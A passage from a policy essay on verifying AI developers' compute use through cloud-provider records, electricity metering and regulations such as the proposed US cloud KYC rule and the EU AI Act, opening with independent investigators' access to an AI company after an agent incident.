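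METR took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, has by law. That comparison seems right for serious incidents, because an investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

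METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all evaluators, longer-term access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold some material.

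### Providers that own part of their customers

A cloud provider's bill, like an Exchequer tally, is reliable partly because the provider and the customer have opposed interests in how many chip-hours it records. The provider's financial auditor also has to test the billing records, because they determine the provider's revenue. Charges don't depend on the kind of work, so neither check covers a claim that a job was inference rather than training.

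Several large providers have invested in the developers that rent their machines. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, then worth about $500 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. If Microsoft had reported a violation and the report had cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft's stake would have lost about $13.5 billion, not counting any lost sales. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Google also competes with it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships can give the cloud company a share of revenue, some control over the developer and access to sensitive information.

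A provider that has invested in its customer also has a reason to watch it closely, and could lose far more from a disaster than from raising an awkward question. That is a reason to let the provider keep the records, but it should not decide which ones the verifier sees. The verifier should receive usage totals automatically, as the National Futures Association receives balances from brokers' banks, so that the provider never has to decide whether to report its own customer.

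Some developers own their data centres and have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies computing to itself, so that it cannot escape them by calling the work internal. The company would still be keeping the record of its own activity, however. Rahman and Tajdari add that an operator who controls the machines could tamper with the readings unless the chips prevented it.

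The electricity company can provide an independent record of how much electricity a data centre used, which limits how much computing it could have done. Suppose a data centre draws 72 million kilowatt-hours in a month, and each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The site could have run for up to about 51 million chip-hours. If the developer declares 30 million chip-hours, which would take 42 million kilowatt-hours, it has to explain what used the other 30 million kilowatt-hours. Idle chips and inefficient cooling might account for some of it. If the site also has its own generators, the electricity company's figure doesn't set this limit unless somebody meters those too.

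### The rules in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large models that could help in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, describes this as a "Know Your Customer" rule like those in other industries. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since. The executive order that called for the training reports ended in January 2025. Cloud providers still have to consider export controls, and guidance from May 2025 warns them about customers who train models for certain foreign military uses.

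The EU's AI Act puts the main reporting duty on the model's developer. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will. On the earlier assumptions, that is about 7 million chip-hours. The Act does not require cloud providers to identify the customers who train such models or to send the Commission their usage figures. The Commission can ask the developer for documents, but any cloud bill it gets this way comes through the developer rather than directly from the cloud provider.

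Separate EU rules require cloud providers to report serious security incidents affecting their own services, with a first warning within 24 hours. Larger data centres must also report their energy use every year. Both kinds of report could help a verifier, but operators supply the energy figures themselves, and a verifier could not identify a 58-day training run from an annual total.

### Confidentiality, surveillance and cost

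Usage records can reveal a company's plans. For example, a sudden increase in chip-hours may show competitors that a developer is training a new model. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of this information and could withhold it unless a law or warrant required them to share it. This addresses concerns about disclosure to the regulator better than concerns about providers that compete with their customers. Those providers should at least keep usage records away from the staff who build their own models.

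Some people have a broader fear that governments will use cloud providers to watch everybody. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to very large users, and point out that European privacy law mainly protects individuals, not companies. But Parliament or Congress could set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations today and make it much lower in ten years. A better safeguard is to limit the kind of data collected as well as the number of customers covered. If a regulator receives only monthly chip-hours, it cannot use them to read anyone's emails, even if the rule covers many companies.

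The Commerce Department's proposal also drew objections over cost. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's note to clients by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, calls it potentially burdensome. The definition of cloud services would have included services that only look up website addresses or speed up the delivery of web pages, neither of which can be used to train a model. Restricting the duty to providers with large numbers of AI chips would remove most of this burden.

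How much measurement slows a workload depends on the method. One existing tool identifies AI workloads from detailed performance data, but it makes them take 13 to 54 times as long, according to figures Rahman and Tajdari quote. The readings Rahman and Tajdari take themselves do not measurably slow the chip. Verifying customers and investigating false alarms would still take staff time, and a customer who dislikes the checks could move to a country without them. Heim and colleagues therefore think the scheme needs international agreement. The owners of a small AI-run company can simply choose a provider that sends usage records to their auditor and close any other cloud accounts they find.
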